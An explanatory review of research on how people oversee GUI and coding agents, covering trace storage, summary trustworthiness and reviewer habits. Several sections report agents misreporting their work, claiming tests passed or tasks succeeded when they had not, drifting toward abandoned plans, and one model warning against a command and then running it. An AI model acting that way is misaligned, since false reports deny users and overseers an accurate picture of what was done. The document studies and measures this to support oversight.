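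Suppose an agent takes 12 steps, about the average in the web runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed. If the software saves one screenshot before the first step and one after each step, it stores 13 images. An uncompressed screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels takes about 3.1 MB, at three bytes per pixel. If compression reduces this to a tenth, each image takes about 0.3 MB and the whole run about 4 MB.

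If a short text log uses 500 bytes per step, enough for a click with its coordinates and a sentence or two of commentary, the run takes 6 KB. A log that includes the text of each page would be much larger. Anthropic's transcripts return up to 10,000 bytes of each tool input and of each text entry in a result, unless the administrator asks for more. With one input and one text entry per step, both at the limit, the run takes 0.24 MB.

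The table scales this up to an organisation with 1,000 runs a day. Microsoft's default retention period for detailed logs is seven days, and Anthropic's default for local transcripts is six years.

| Record | One run | 7 days of runs | 6 years of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 3.9 MB | 27 GB | 8.5 TB |
| Short text log | 6 KB | 42 MB | 13 GB |
| Text log at the 10,000-byte limits | 0.24 MB | 1.7 GB | 0.53 TB |

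On these assumptions, the screenshots take 650 times as much space as the short log and about 16 times as much as the long one. Both ratios depend heavily on the set-up. A screen with twice the width and height has four times as many pixels. Cua can attach a screenshot to three events in one step (the model's step, its thinking and the action), which would bring the run to 37 images and about 11 MB. Text logs can also grow quickly. The 3.5 MB of logs that Pluto Security found is nearly as much as all the screenshots in this example.

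Most large companies could afford to store 8.5 TB, so storage cost alone seems a weak reason to discard images after a week. Six years of screenshots of employees' mailboxes and customer records would be a much bigger problem if someone stole them.

### How defaults limit usage studies

People can open only the records a product offers. Google doesn't document any way to open old screenshots from auto browse, so even if users never looked at them, that wouldn't be evidence that they prefer text.

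Copilot Studio could mislead a researcher in the opposite direction. Its transcript shows a screenshot with every action, so a builder who scrolls through to read the reasoning technically views all the images. The replay takes an extra click, and under the default settings it may be gone after a week. Someone reviewing a run on day ten might therefore use only the transcript, even if they would have preferred the replay.

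A study would need to report which records existed, which were visible at once and which had expired. A study with a research interface such as Magentic-UI tests only one layout. Commercial layouts also change quickly, and a study of how people used ChatGPT agent's screenshots would now describe a product that OpenAI has withdrawn.

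## How far can the agent's own summary be trusted?

How far an agent's own summary can be trusted depends on how much of the work it covers and how often it is wrong. The largest study of coverage is about coding agents, which edit files and run commands instead of clicking through windows. Most research on GUI agents is narrower and measures how often an agent reports success after it has failed.

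### How much of the work a summary covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 agent actions in total, from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings from developers who used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final report to the developer in each session that had all three.

A language model split each report into separate claims. Matching rules, and a model where the rules failed, then linked each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched. For a log L and a report R:

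Om(L, R) = 1 − |{a ∈ L : some claim c ∈ R matches a}| / |L|

Suppose the agent in the invented train booking took 12 actions and then wrote, "I bought your ticket to York for Friday. The train leaves at 7:45." The first sentence matches the click on "Pay" and the second matches the click that selected the train. The summary covers two of the 12 actions, so omission is 1 − 2/12 = 0.83. The agent actually chose Saturday, but adding "I chose Friday in the calendar" would still lower omission to 0.75, because the claim would match the calendar click and omission doesn't measure whether claims are accurate.

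In the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable because each claim can match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and with those numbers omission cannot fall below 0.93. Median omission was 0.949, equivalent to matching three of 59 actions. A sentence such as "I updated all the tests" may describe ten edits but counts as one match. Few developers would want a report that mentions every file the agent opened.

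Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, which is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. They gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. They scored the list with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both invented and missing actions. If m of the listed actions match the log, F1 is 2m divided by the sum of the listed and logged action counts. A model that correctly inferred two clicks from the train summary would score 2 × 2 / (2 + 12) = 0.29.

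The mean score across 5,289 sessions was 0.202 and the median was 0.143. Much of this is also due to short reports, since a model that correctly inferred four actions out of 59 would score only 0.13. The model was also told not to guess at actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. A developer reading the same report would make such guesses, and many would be right. No people took part in this test, so the score doesn't measure how much developers understand from a report.

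An incomplete report is only a weak sign of problems with the agent's work. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Recoverability was also unrelated to how closely the agent had followed its plan.

### Drift toward the plan

In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether an agent's report then describes what it did or what it had said it would do.

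Researchers turned the agent's plan, log and report into sequences of action types, then calculated how much of the report's sequence appears, in the same order, in each of the other two. Their index is the share found in the plan minus the share found in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops, but reports completing all three planned steps. All three reported steps are in the plan and two are in the log, so the index is 3/3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33.

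Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). In the sessions where they departed furthest, the typical report was closer to the abandoned plan than to the log.

Part of this correlation follows from how the index is defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index cannot be positive. But the definition doesn't force the index to be positive when the agent abandons its plan, so the drift is probably real. The drift doesn't prove that the reports were false, because the index compares only the type and order of the actions. Still, someone who approved a plan could easily take a similar report as confirmation that the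 agent followed it.

### False claims by coding agents

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, and it found no support for 35.3% of them. To test the judge, they coded 99 claims by hand without looking at its verdicts. Their coding matched the model's verdicts on only 56% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, not far above chance. The model accepted 66 of the claims as supported, while the hand coding accepted 36. They note that such a lenient judge probably undercounts false reports, but draw no other conclusion about how often reports are false.

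The hand coding turned up some clear cases of false reports. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project, but its log contained no command to create one.

A later study of the same collection gives a more reliable rate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). One author annotated the reports and another checked the annotations. They count a claim as unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the records establish, so some of these claims may be true.

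Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were inaccurate or unsupported. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of them. It had misreported whether or when an action took place, or what the action changed, in only 3.8%. In a typical case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to an online repository and reported "Done". It had done all of this, but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged.

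The real gap between these two percentages may be smaller. The sample contains only claims that someone noticed, and a user is much more likely to notice a fix that doesn't work than a misreported step.

The records often contain enough evidence to show that a report is inflated. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of those the annotators had marked. A version given guidance on the common patterns found 87.0%, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

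None of these results come from GUI agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a suitable dataset outside coding, but one candidate, GUI-Odyssey, stores only actions and screen coordinates, not the agent's prose.

### False reports of success by GUI agents

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed 2026 figures for GUI agents in *CURA*. They ran an agent based on the model qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses ordinary programs on an Ubuntu desktop. The agent fully completed 290 tasks and failed 71. In 64 of the 71 failures, or 90%, it ended by claiming success. Of the other seven failures, six reached the step limit and one was stopped by a content filter. The agent could declare failure, but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model.

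The agent claimed success in 331 runs and was right in 267 of them, or 80.7%. Its overall success rate was 80.3%, so its claims gave a user almost no evidence about whether it had succeeded. Kumar and colleagues found that the claims of a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, were a little more informative, because 44.9% of them were correct while it completed only 32.1% of the tasks. But a user who believed those claims would still have been wrong more than half the time.

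The agent sometimes mentioned trouble in its running commentary but not in its final summary. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later declared the task done. Kumar and colleagues searched the commentary for phrases about being stuck or changing approach, and found them in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, which gave such phrases more chances to appear. In 61 of the 64 false claims of success, the agent acknowledged no obstacle.

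These figures describe one system on one benchmark. They also count runs that earned partial credit as failures, so some of the 64 claims may have been mostly true. The system had a separate opening stage that checked whether each task was possible, and this stage refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and no others. The agent's problem was recognising or admitting failure once it had started a task.

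The share of failures that agents falsely report as successes varies a lot between models. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers agents that handle tasks in personal apps by writing code. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures on one benchmark, with individual models ranging from 13% to 89%.

One cause is that agents stop checking too early. In some runs in *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, an agent tried to save, send or submit something and then declared the task complete without looking at the result. Other agents checked only that a file existed or that a command had returned without an error, not that the contents were right.

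Looking at the screen again may not show whether the agent's summary is true. In a case from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent was supposed to silence notifications on an Ubuntu computer and claimed to have turned on "Do Not Disturb". A second agent checking its work found the screenshots inconclusive. It then inspected the computer directly, including the system settings, and concluded that the task had failed.

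### When an agent's reasoning and actions disagree

A reviewer who reads the agent's commentary instead of its summary may find doubts that the summary leaves out, but an agent can also write one thing and do another. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks with instructions that are ambiguous, contradictory or harmful in context. "Blind" here means pursuing a goal regardless of the consequences.

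In one task, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, although that setting lets every account on the computer read, change and run them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that this was insecure and recommended 700, which restricts access to the owner. It then described the next step "if you still want to proceed", but issued the command for 777 in the same message. Someone who read only the text would think the agent was waiting for an answer, and would need the action log to find out that it wasn't.

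Shayegani and colleagues call this a thought–action disconnect. They found it by reading runs and don't say how often it happens. (Their main figure, an average of 80.8%, is the share of tasks in which agents showed an intention to pursue the goal blindly.) The disconnect was more evident when the prompt told agents to consider safety and context. These prompts made agents behave somewhat better overall, but in some runs they seem to have improved the reasoning without changing the action.

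### Why one automated judge ignores the final response

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites. Their automated judge, WebJudge, receives the task, the agent's actions and a selection of screenshots, but not the agent's final response. The researchers left the response out partly for fairness, because some agents don't give one, and partly because the responses often contained invented details.

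In one run, the user wanted to see Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and the agent listed cars in Wisconsin and California as though they were nearby. In another, it described a job as one of the most recent although it had never sorted the listings by date. Unlike WebJudge, the older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark reads the agent's final response, and Xue and colleagues blame such false claims for many of the failed runs it marked as successful. With the same underlying model, WebJudge agreed with human verdicts on 85.7% of runs and the WebVoyager judge on 78.7%. The two judges also receive different screenshots, and only WebJudge sees the list of actions, so the final response may not account for the whole difference.

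Later results suggest that better judges are harder to mislead. Rosset and colleagues measured how many failed runs each judge passed in a set of 140 runs. The WebVoyager judge passed 45% of the failed runs when it ran on GPT-4o, and WebJudge passed 22% when it ran on o4-mini. When both ran on GPT-5.2, the rates fell to 10% and 7%. Rosset and colleagues' own verifier, also based on GPT-5.2, reads the final response but gives priority to the screenshots. It passed only 1% of the failed runs but rejected about a third of the successful ones.

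Checking the agent's response against the screen seems better than ignoring it, especially when the user asked a question, because then the response is the result. WebJudge might well pass an agent that opened the right research abstract but reported the wrong number from it.

### Claims about actions and claims about outcomes

How much checking a summary needs depends on what kind of claims it makes. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted, 62.7% were about an action the agent had taken, 32.0% were about an outcome and 5.3% were about something the agent had not done. A log can confirm or refute a claim about an action, but a claim about an outcome requires evidence of the final state. In the train booking, the difference looks like this:

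| Claim | Kind | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "I clicked Pay." | Action | The action log, with the preceding screenshot if the log gives only coordinates |
| "I didn't click on the insurance option." | Non-action | A complete action log, with screenshots to identify the clicks |
| "Your booking doesn't include insurance." | Outcome | The receipt or the booking page |
| "Your ticket is for Friday." | Outcome | The ticket or the booking page |

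The difference between the two claims about insurance matters if the website ticked the box in advance, because the agent could then truthfully say that it never touched the option even though the user paid for the insurance. A log can also overstate what ended up in the cart, as in the pizza order, where it listed three added items and the cart held two.

Claims about actions are easier to check for coding agents than for GUI agents, because a coding log usually contains the commands the agent ran. If a coding agent says it opened a pull request, for example, a reader can search the log for the command that creates one.

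*VeriCUA* builds this distinction into an automated checker. It treats the agent's completion message as "asserted" evidence, which can suggest where to look but cannot by itself establish that the agent met a requirement. The checker also needs "attested" evidence, such as a screenshot taken after the action, the contents of a saved file or a database entry. If the user asked the agent to edit a document, the action log shows that the agent tried, and reading the file shows whether the change was saved. In tests on phones, desktops and scientific software, the checker rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. It could inspect the machine after the run, which a person reading a stored trace usually can't do.

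Better summaries could make some of this checking easier. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark any claimed outcome that no action in the log verified. Yang and colleagues would have agents state what they checked, under which conditions, and what remains unverified. An agent following that advice might end the train booking with "I clicked Pay and the site showed a confirmation page. I have not checked the date on the ticket." Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether reports like this change what people accept.

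## Which records do people open when they check?

People who check a GUI agent's work mostly start with the result, and many open the record of its steps only if something looks wrong. When they look further, they tend to combine several records and often visit the website itself. The evidence comes mainly from three small studies in which researchers watched 34 people in total use agents or review their runs. Interviews with software developers suggest similar habits in everyday work.

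### What twelve people used in Magentic-UI

The first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives the most direct count. The twelve participants were familiar with agents but had never used Magentic-UI. After a demonstration, each person ran three tasks at once, so they had to leave one run and come back to another. Each then ran a task of their own. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

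In Magentic-UI, an icon beside an action in the text log opened the matching screenshot. Participants could also take over the browser, look at the agent's code or ask it questions in the chat.

| What participants used to check | Participants, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Screenshots | 7 |
| Live view | 7 |
| Text | 6 |
| Taking over the browser | 4 |
| Code | 3 |
| Chat | 2 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list the participants behind each count, which shows who used more than one kind of record. Five of the six people who used the text also used screenshots, and the sixth used the live view, so nobody in the lists relied on text alone. Of the eleven people who used screenshots or the live view, five are not listed as using the text.

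The twelfth participant said they preferred reviewing text but appears in none of the lists, so the lists are probably incomplete. The researchers based their findings on what people said and did during the session, not on a record of clicks or eye movements. The text was also on screen by default, so a participant could easily have read a line of it without saying so.

Four participants preferred the visual elements and one preferred text. Five wanted marks on the screenshots to show them where to look. One participant described losing track of what the agent was doing and then using the screenshots to go through the key points. But nine complained that the material they had to review, which included screenshots, reasoning text and plans, was too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps.

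The preference for images may depend on the layout. In the researchers' last study, which used a version with no live view, all twelve participants consulted the text log at some point.

All this checking left a lot of errors in place. Participants and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong:

| Task | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 |
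| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a false entry in the log. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. The researchers were fairly generous in what they counted as correct. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided this was probably good enough.

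The aquarium task went worst. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

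These failure counts can't show which record works best. Everyone could use all the records, edit the plan and try again, and the researchers didn't match each error to the record that would have exposed it.

### Starting from the result

Four of the twelve participants focused on the final result rather than the trace. Another four checked further only when something in the output looked unlikely or wrong. One of them said they started with the summary and, if anything seemed inaccurate, opened the details and compared them with the screenshots.

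Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but didn't check. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed much the same order in a study of eight people. Each participant did five tasks, spread over three agents with different records:

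- Manus had a list of steps, each of which opened a screenshot.
- ChatGPT agent combined the activity text with the screenshots, and users moved through the run with a slider.
- Browser Use had only a playback of screenshots, with no list of actions.

Participants typically began by comparing the final screenshot with what they expected. If it looked wrong, they skimmed the list of actions or slid through the screenshots for an overview. They then went back to the beginning and read the description and reasoning for each step alongside its image. Once they found the mistake, they told the agent how to fix it.

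Participants checked the result in all 40 trials, searched for the error in 35 and made a correction in 33. This order partly reflects the researchers' instructions to confirm only at the end in four of the five tasks. A more informative finding is that people then used text and images together when the agent offered both.

They had good reason to, because the most common error in the study was a mismatch between the listed action and what happened on the screen. In one travel booking, the list recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. This is almost the same mistake as in the invented train booking.

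Starting from the end can save a lot of reading. Zhou and colleagues model a run as a chain of steps in which the agent never recovers from a mistake. In a simplified version with n steps, each correct with probability p, the final state is correct with probability pⁿ. The first mistake falls on step m with probability pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p). Suppose a reviewer opens the steps only when the final screen is wrong, then reads from the beginning until the first mistake. The expected number of steps they open is:

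E = 1·(1 − p) + 2·p(1 − p) + … + n·pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p)

With 12 steps and p = 0.95, the final state is correct 54% of the time and E is about 2.7. Someone who reviews every step opens 12 records. Even in failed runs, that reviewer reaches the first mistake after about six steps on average.

The saving depends on the final screen showing the error. If the agent left a pre-ticked insurance box ticked and the final screen doesn't list the insurance, a reviewer who starts there has no reason to open anything else.

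Participants failed to identify an error in five trials. Two involved hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as a mistake, since the agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. In the other three, which involved the cooking game Overcooked, participants could see that the result was wrong but didn't find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

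All three game failures happened with Browser Use, the agent that had no list of actions. Browser Use was the only agent that played the game, and it did nothing else in the study, so people's difficulty in locating the mistake may have come from the game rather than the lack of text.

Seven of the eight participants disliked having to wait until the end to check. In a later experiment with 48 people, Zhou and colleagues used the full version of their model to schedule checks partway through. Tasks took 13.5% less time on average than with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred the earlier checks. Everyone used the same interface, with clickable steps, so the experiment compared the timing of checks and not the kinds of record.

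### How much of a trace matters

Most of a trace is irrelevant to the agent's answer. Before building HANSEL, Zhang and colleagues spent about 20 hours labelling every step in the 96 web runs mentioned earlier. They called a step "evidence" if a person would need it to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. Such a step might contain a search query, a selected filter or a price that the agent used.

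Only 297 of the 1,177 steps (25.2%) qualified. In an average run, that was three steps out of twelve and two pages out of five. The rest were things like loading homepages, scrolling, retrying failed actions and following plans that the agent later dropped. Two researchers labelled the steps independently and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80.

A careful reviewer would probably need more than this quarter. The labelling rules exclude a step if the agent looked at something and then left it out of the answer, but a cheaper apartment that the agent saw and ignored could prove the answer wrong. Because the labels concern the answer, they also wouldn't identify an unrelated side effect, such as a newsletter sign-up.

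### Redoing the task with the log as directions

Zhang and colleagues then watched 14 people at a university check eight answers from web agents, four of which were wrong. Eight of the participants had never used an AI tool's agent mode. The tasks were all lookups, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit or working out whether a family would save money with a museum membership. Participants had five minutes per task and could use any website or search engine.

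Each participant did four tasks with HANSEL and four with a more ordinary interface that showed the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. Both interfaces let participants open the agent's full step-by-step trajectory. The paper doesn't say whether that trajectory included screenshots.

The researchers coded the screen recordings as a series of moves between the answer, the trajectory, the links and an external browser. Of the 272 moves in the 42 baseline trials that ended in a correct answer, 39.0% were between the agent's answer and the external browser, and 18.8% were between the trajectory and the browser.

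People mostly used the trajectory as directions for repeating the agent's steps on the website and comparing the results. In one task, the agent had to find the most played game on the Steam Deck, a handheld games console, and count certain reviews of it. One participant kept returning to the trajectory to copy the agent's sorting and filtering steps one by one. Overall, people left the trajectory 33 times. They went to the browser 29 of those times and straight to submitting an answer only three times.

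In ten of the 42 trials, participants went to the browser first and started doing the task themselves. Some people checked in a similar way in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who suspect that this made the results of the two interfaces they compared more similar.

Redoing a task provides evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. If the agent misclicked but wrote that it had set the right filter, a person who redoes the task with the correct filter will get a different result. This explains why people with only a link and a log could still do fairly well in the baseline.

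The method takes time, though, and the experiment can't show whether checking was quicker than doing the task without an agent, because nobody did that. A person who follows the log too closely can also repeat the agent's mistake. In the apartment task, the agent searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit, so copying its search rather than starting from the original request would produce the same wrong apartment.

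Many errands can't be repeated. The user in the train example can't sensibly buy another ticket to see whether the first purchase was correct, but they can open the booking on the rail company's website.

The percentages are shares of moves, not of people, so one participant who goes back and forth ten times has a large effect on them. They also come only from trials with a correct final answer, so they leave out how people behaved when they missed an error.

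### Reopening pages in the state the agent saw

HANSEL tries to remove most of the work of redoing a task. An ordinary link often leads to a default page, without the search terms, filters or sort order that the agent used. HANSEL restores them as follows:

1. It converts the agent's log into the step notation described earlier.
2. A language model, GPT-5.4, picks out the pages that led to the answer and the passages or settings to highlight. Its instructions tell it to drop blocked pages and abandoned plans.
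3. The software finds the clicks, typing and scrolling that the agent performed on each of those pages.
4. It opens the page in a built-in browser and repeats those actions, then adds the highlights.

The user gets a working page and can continue from where the agent stopped. In the apartment example, they could change the location to Detroit and keep the student filter and the price order.

These are live pages, so their content may have changed since the run. If a fare has gone up, HANSEL displays the new fare with the agent's old filters. An original screenshot is therefore better evidence of what the agent saw, though the live page is better for checking current information.

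HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages that the researchers had labelled as evidence, and 80.2% of the pages it selected had that label. The model sometimes treated its own reasoning as text from the page, so there was nothing on the page to highlight.

Participants changed their habits considerably when they had these pages. The table covers the trials that ended in a correct answer:

| Record or place | Opened first, baseline | Last before submitting, baseline | Opened first, HANSEL | Last before submitting, HANSEL |
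|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source links | 24 | 0 | Not offered | Not offered |
| Step-by-step trajectory | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| HANSEL's evidence pages | Not offered | Not offered | 44 | 26 |
| External browser | 10 | 34 | 0 | 13 |
| Agent's answer | – | 4 | – | 7 |
| Nothing further | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total trials | 42 | 42 | 46 | 46 |

With HANSEL, participants finished half of these trials without leaving the interface, compared with two of 42 in the baseline. They also opened the trajectory far less often, five times in total versus 33.

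The effects on speed and confidence were clearer than the effect on accuracy:

| Measure | Baseline | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time for correctly answered tasks | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Correct final answers | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
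| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Zhang and colleagues estimate that HANSEL saved about 43 seconds per correct answer. The estimate was about 45 seconds when they included incorrect answers, so the time saved doesn't seem to depend on excluding them.

Accuracy differed by four answers out of 56, which wasn't statistically significant, and only two of those four came from tasks in which the agent was wrong. But confidence rose by more than a point. Zhang and colleagues saw some participants use the pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others only checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, then accepted the answer without examining whether those steps were right.

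Participants rated the highlights at 4.79 out of 5 for usefulness, the ability to interact with the pages at 4.64 and the titled evidence pages at 4.43. They gave the trajectory 3.36 and the source links 3.14. Yet people in the baseline most often opened the source links first. People may open whatever gets them to the website fastest, even if they don't find it especially useful.

Participants can also give ratings that they think will please the researchers, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In this case their behaviour supports the ratings, because they opened the evidence pages in all 56 HANSEL trials.

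Even so, the experiment can't show which part of HANSEL helped. HANSEL gave participants fewer pages to look at than the baseline did, restored the filters, highlighted the passages and had a built-in browser. Any of these could have saved the time. Using the software remotely over Zoom may also have affected participants' behaviour. Six said they moved to an external browser because the embedded pages were too small to read.

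### What developers do in everyday work

The people in these experiments knew that researchers were watching and had little to do except check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents at work. All but one used agents several times a week.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. When they did look at the reasoning or the action log, they usually only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is because the developers broke their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Some noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long.

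Review happened mostly afterwards, and the developers had four common shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One developer looked at the plan and the final result but didn't care what happened in between.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, since test results are much easier to review than code.
- They skimmed the code, the reasoning or the summary of changes for anything odd.
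- They trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge its work, for example when it used an unfamiliar library.

The first shortcut looks risky, because the coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps. It could easily carry over to GUI agents, because Google's auto browse also has users review a plan before it starts. The second shortcut is less likely to carry over, because someone who sends an agent to buy a train ticket doesn't normally have tests to run on the booking.

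How much the developers checked also depended on what was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. A few asked for new material instead of reading what already existed. One had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Such a diagram is easier to understand than the code, but it is another record made by the agent.

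These are the developers' own descriptions, and nobody measured which records they opened. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues also deliberately chose heavy users in well-resourced organisations. People without technical experience may check differently, although they probably don't read the logs more carefully.

Opening a record is also no guarantee that someone will notice the error in it. In the programming experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The researchers followed what participants did in 71 such tasks:

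| What happened | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| They looked at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| They produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| They recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| They fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other means, for a total of 28, or 39%. Almost everyone had checked something, but often the wrong thing, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, participants saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

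Participants' confidence didn't reliably indicate whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

A GUI study that only counts opened screenshots would have the same problem. In the train example, a reviewer could open the right screenshot, see a completed search form and never compare the date with the request.

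### Missing comparisons between screenshots and text

Neither Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study nor the HANSEL experiment gave some people only screenshots and others only text. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering 2025 onwards, found no experiment that did this with GUI agents and no figures on how often users of commercial products open screenshots or logs. Companies may well have such figures in their usage data.

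The closest experiments compare whole interfaces or concern other kinds of agent. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) had 37 people compare a chat interface with TaskVM, which lists what a GUI agent should change, what it must leave alone and what the applications currently display. Both versions replayed runs with the same outcomes. People trusted TaskVM more and felt better able to recover from problems. These findings are about how people perceive an agent, and both feelings could increase without anyone catching more errors.

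In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what research agents had done, such as training an image-recognition model. They took 90 seconds per question with a new interface and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual diagram of a coding agent's run with the agent's ordinary logs. The 20 participants understood runs and located errors better with the diagram. Such a diagram is drawn from the log, though, and doesn't show what was on the screen as a screenshot does.

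Far more people have judged GUI agents from recordings. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,201 usable votes from 1,058 people, who each set a task and compared how two anonymous agents handled it. The interface replayed the two screen recordings side by side. When three annotators independently labelled 100 of the runs, they agreed fairly well on whether the agent had succeeded (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.78). Because the platform supplied the recordings automatically, we can't tell from the votes how many people would have chosen to open one.

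People in all these studies probably checked more than they would at home. In the HANSEL experiment, a researcher was present throughout and had told participants to submit correct answers. Participants in the Magentic-UI study thought aloud, which can also make people more careful. The preferences of twelve technology employees and fourteen people at a university may not be typical.

A direct comparison would need many more judgements than any of the observational studies collected. If people caught 60% of wrong runs with one format and 75% with the other, a standard calculation shows that researchers would need about 150 judgements of wrong runs per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each person contributed several. The HANSEL experiment had 28 such judgements per interface.

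## Do annotated screenshots and checklists help people catch errors?

Annotated screenshots and checklists may make checking faster, but there is little evidence so far that people catch more errors with them. The most direct tests are the second and third studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. In the third study, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with a checklist and annotations, and the same number without them.

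### Three ways to summarise a run

The second study was exploratory. Participants imagined that they had given Magentic-UI a task and come back after it finished, and they had to decide whether its answer was correct. Eight of the twelve had also taken part in the first study. They saw the answer, the full trace and a summary in one of three designs:

- The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A frame around several boxes marks repeated work, such as looking up reviews of six different hikes.
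- The cited text explains the answer in prose and briefly describes how the agent reached it. Underlined names and actions work as links.
- The checklist mostly leaves out the agent's steps. It lists requirements, which must be true for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each one the agent met. It also lists assumptions, which are choices the user never specified, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

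Clicking on part of a summary opened the screenshots that supported it, with the relevant content marked in yellow. For the invented train booking, the checklist might include "The ticket is for Friday", linked to a screenshot with the date field marked in yellow. The checklist might also list a standard-class seat as an assumption.

The questions came from AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming research tasks on the open web. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred questions that participants could not settle from a single screenshot. Each design had its own three questions, and the agent had answered two of them wrongly. Participants could reply "Yes", "No" or "Insufficient information to confirm".

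| Measure | Flowchart | Cited text | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements of right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Mean time per answer | 390 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
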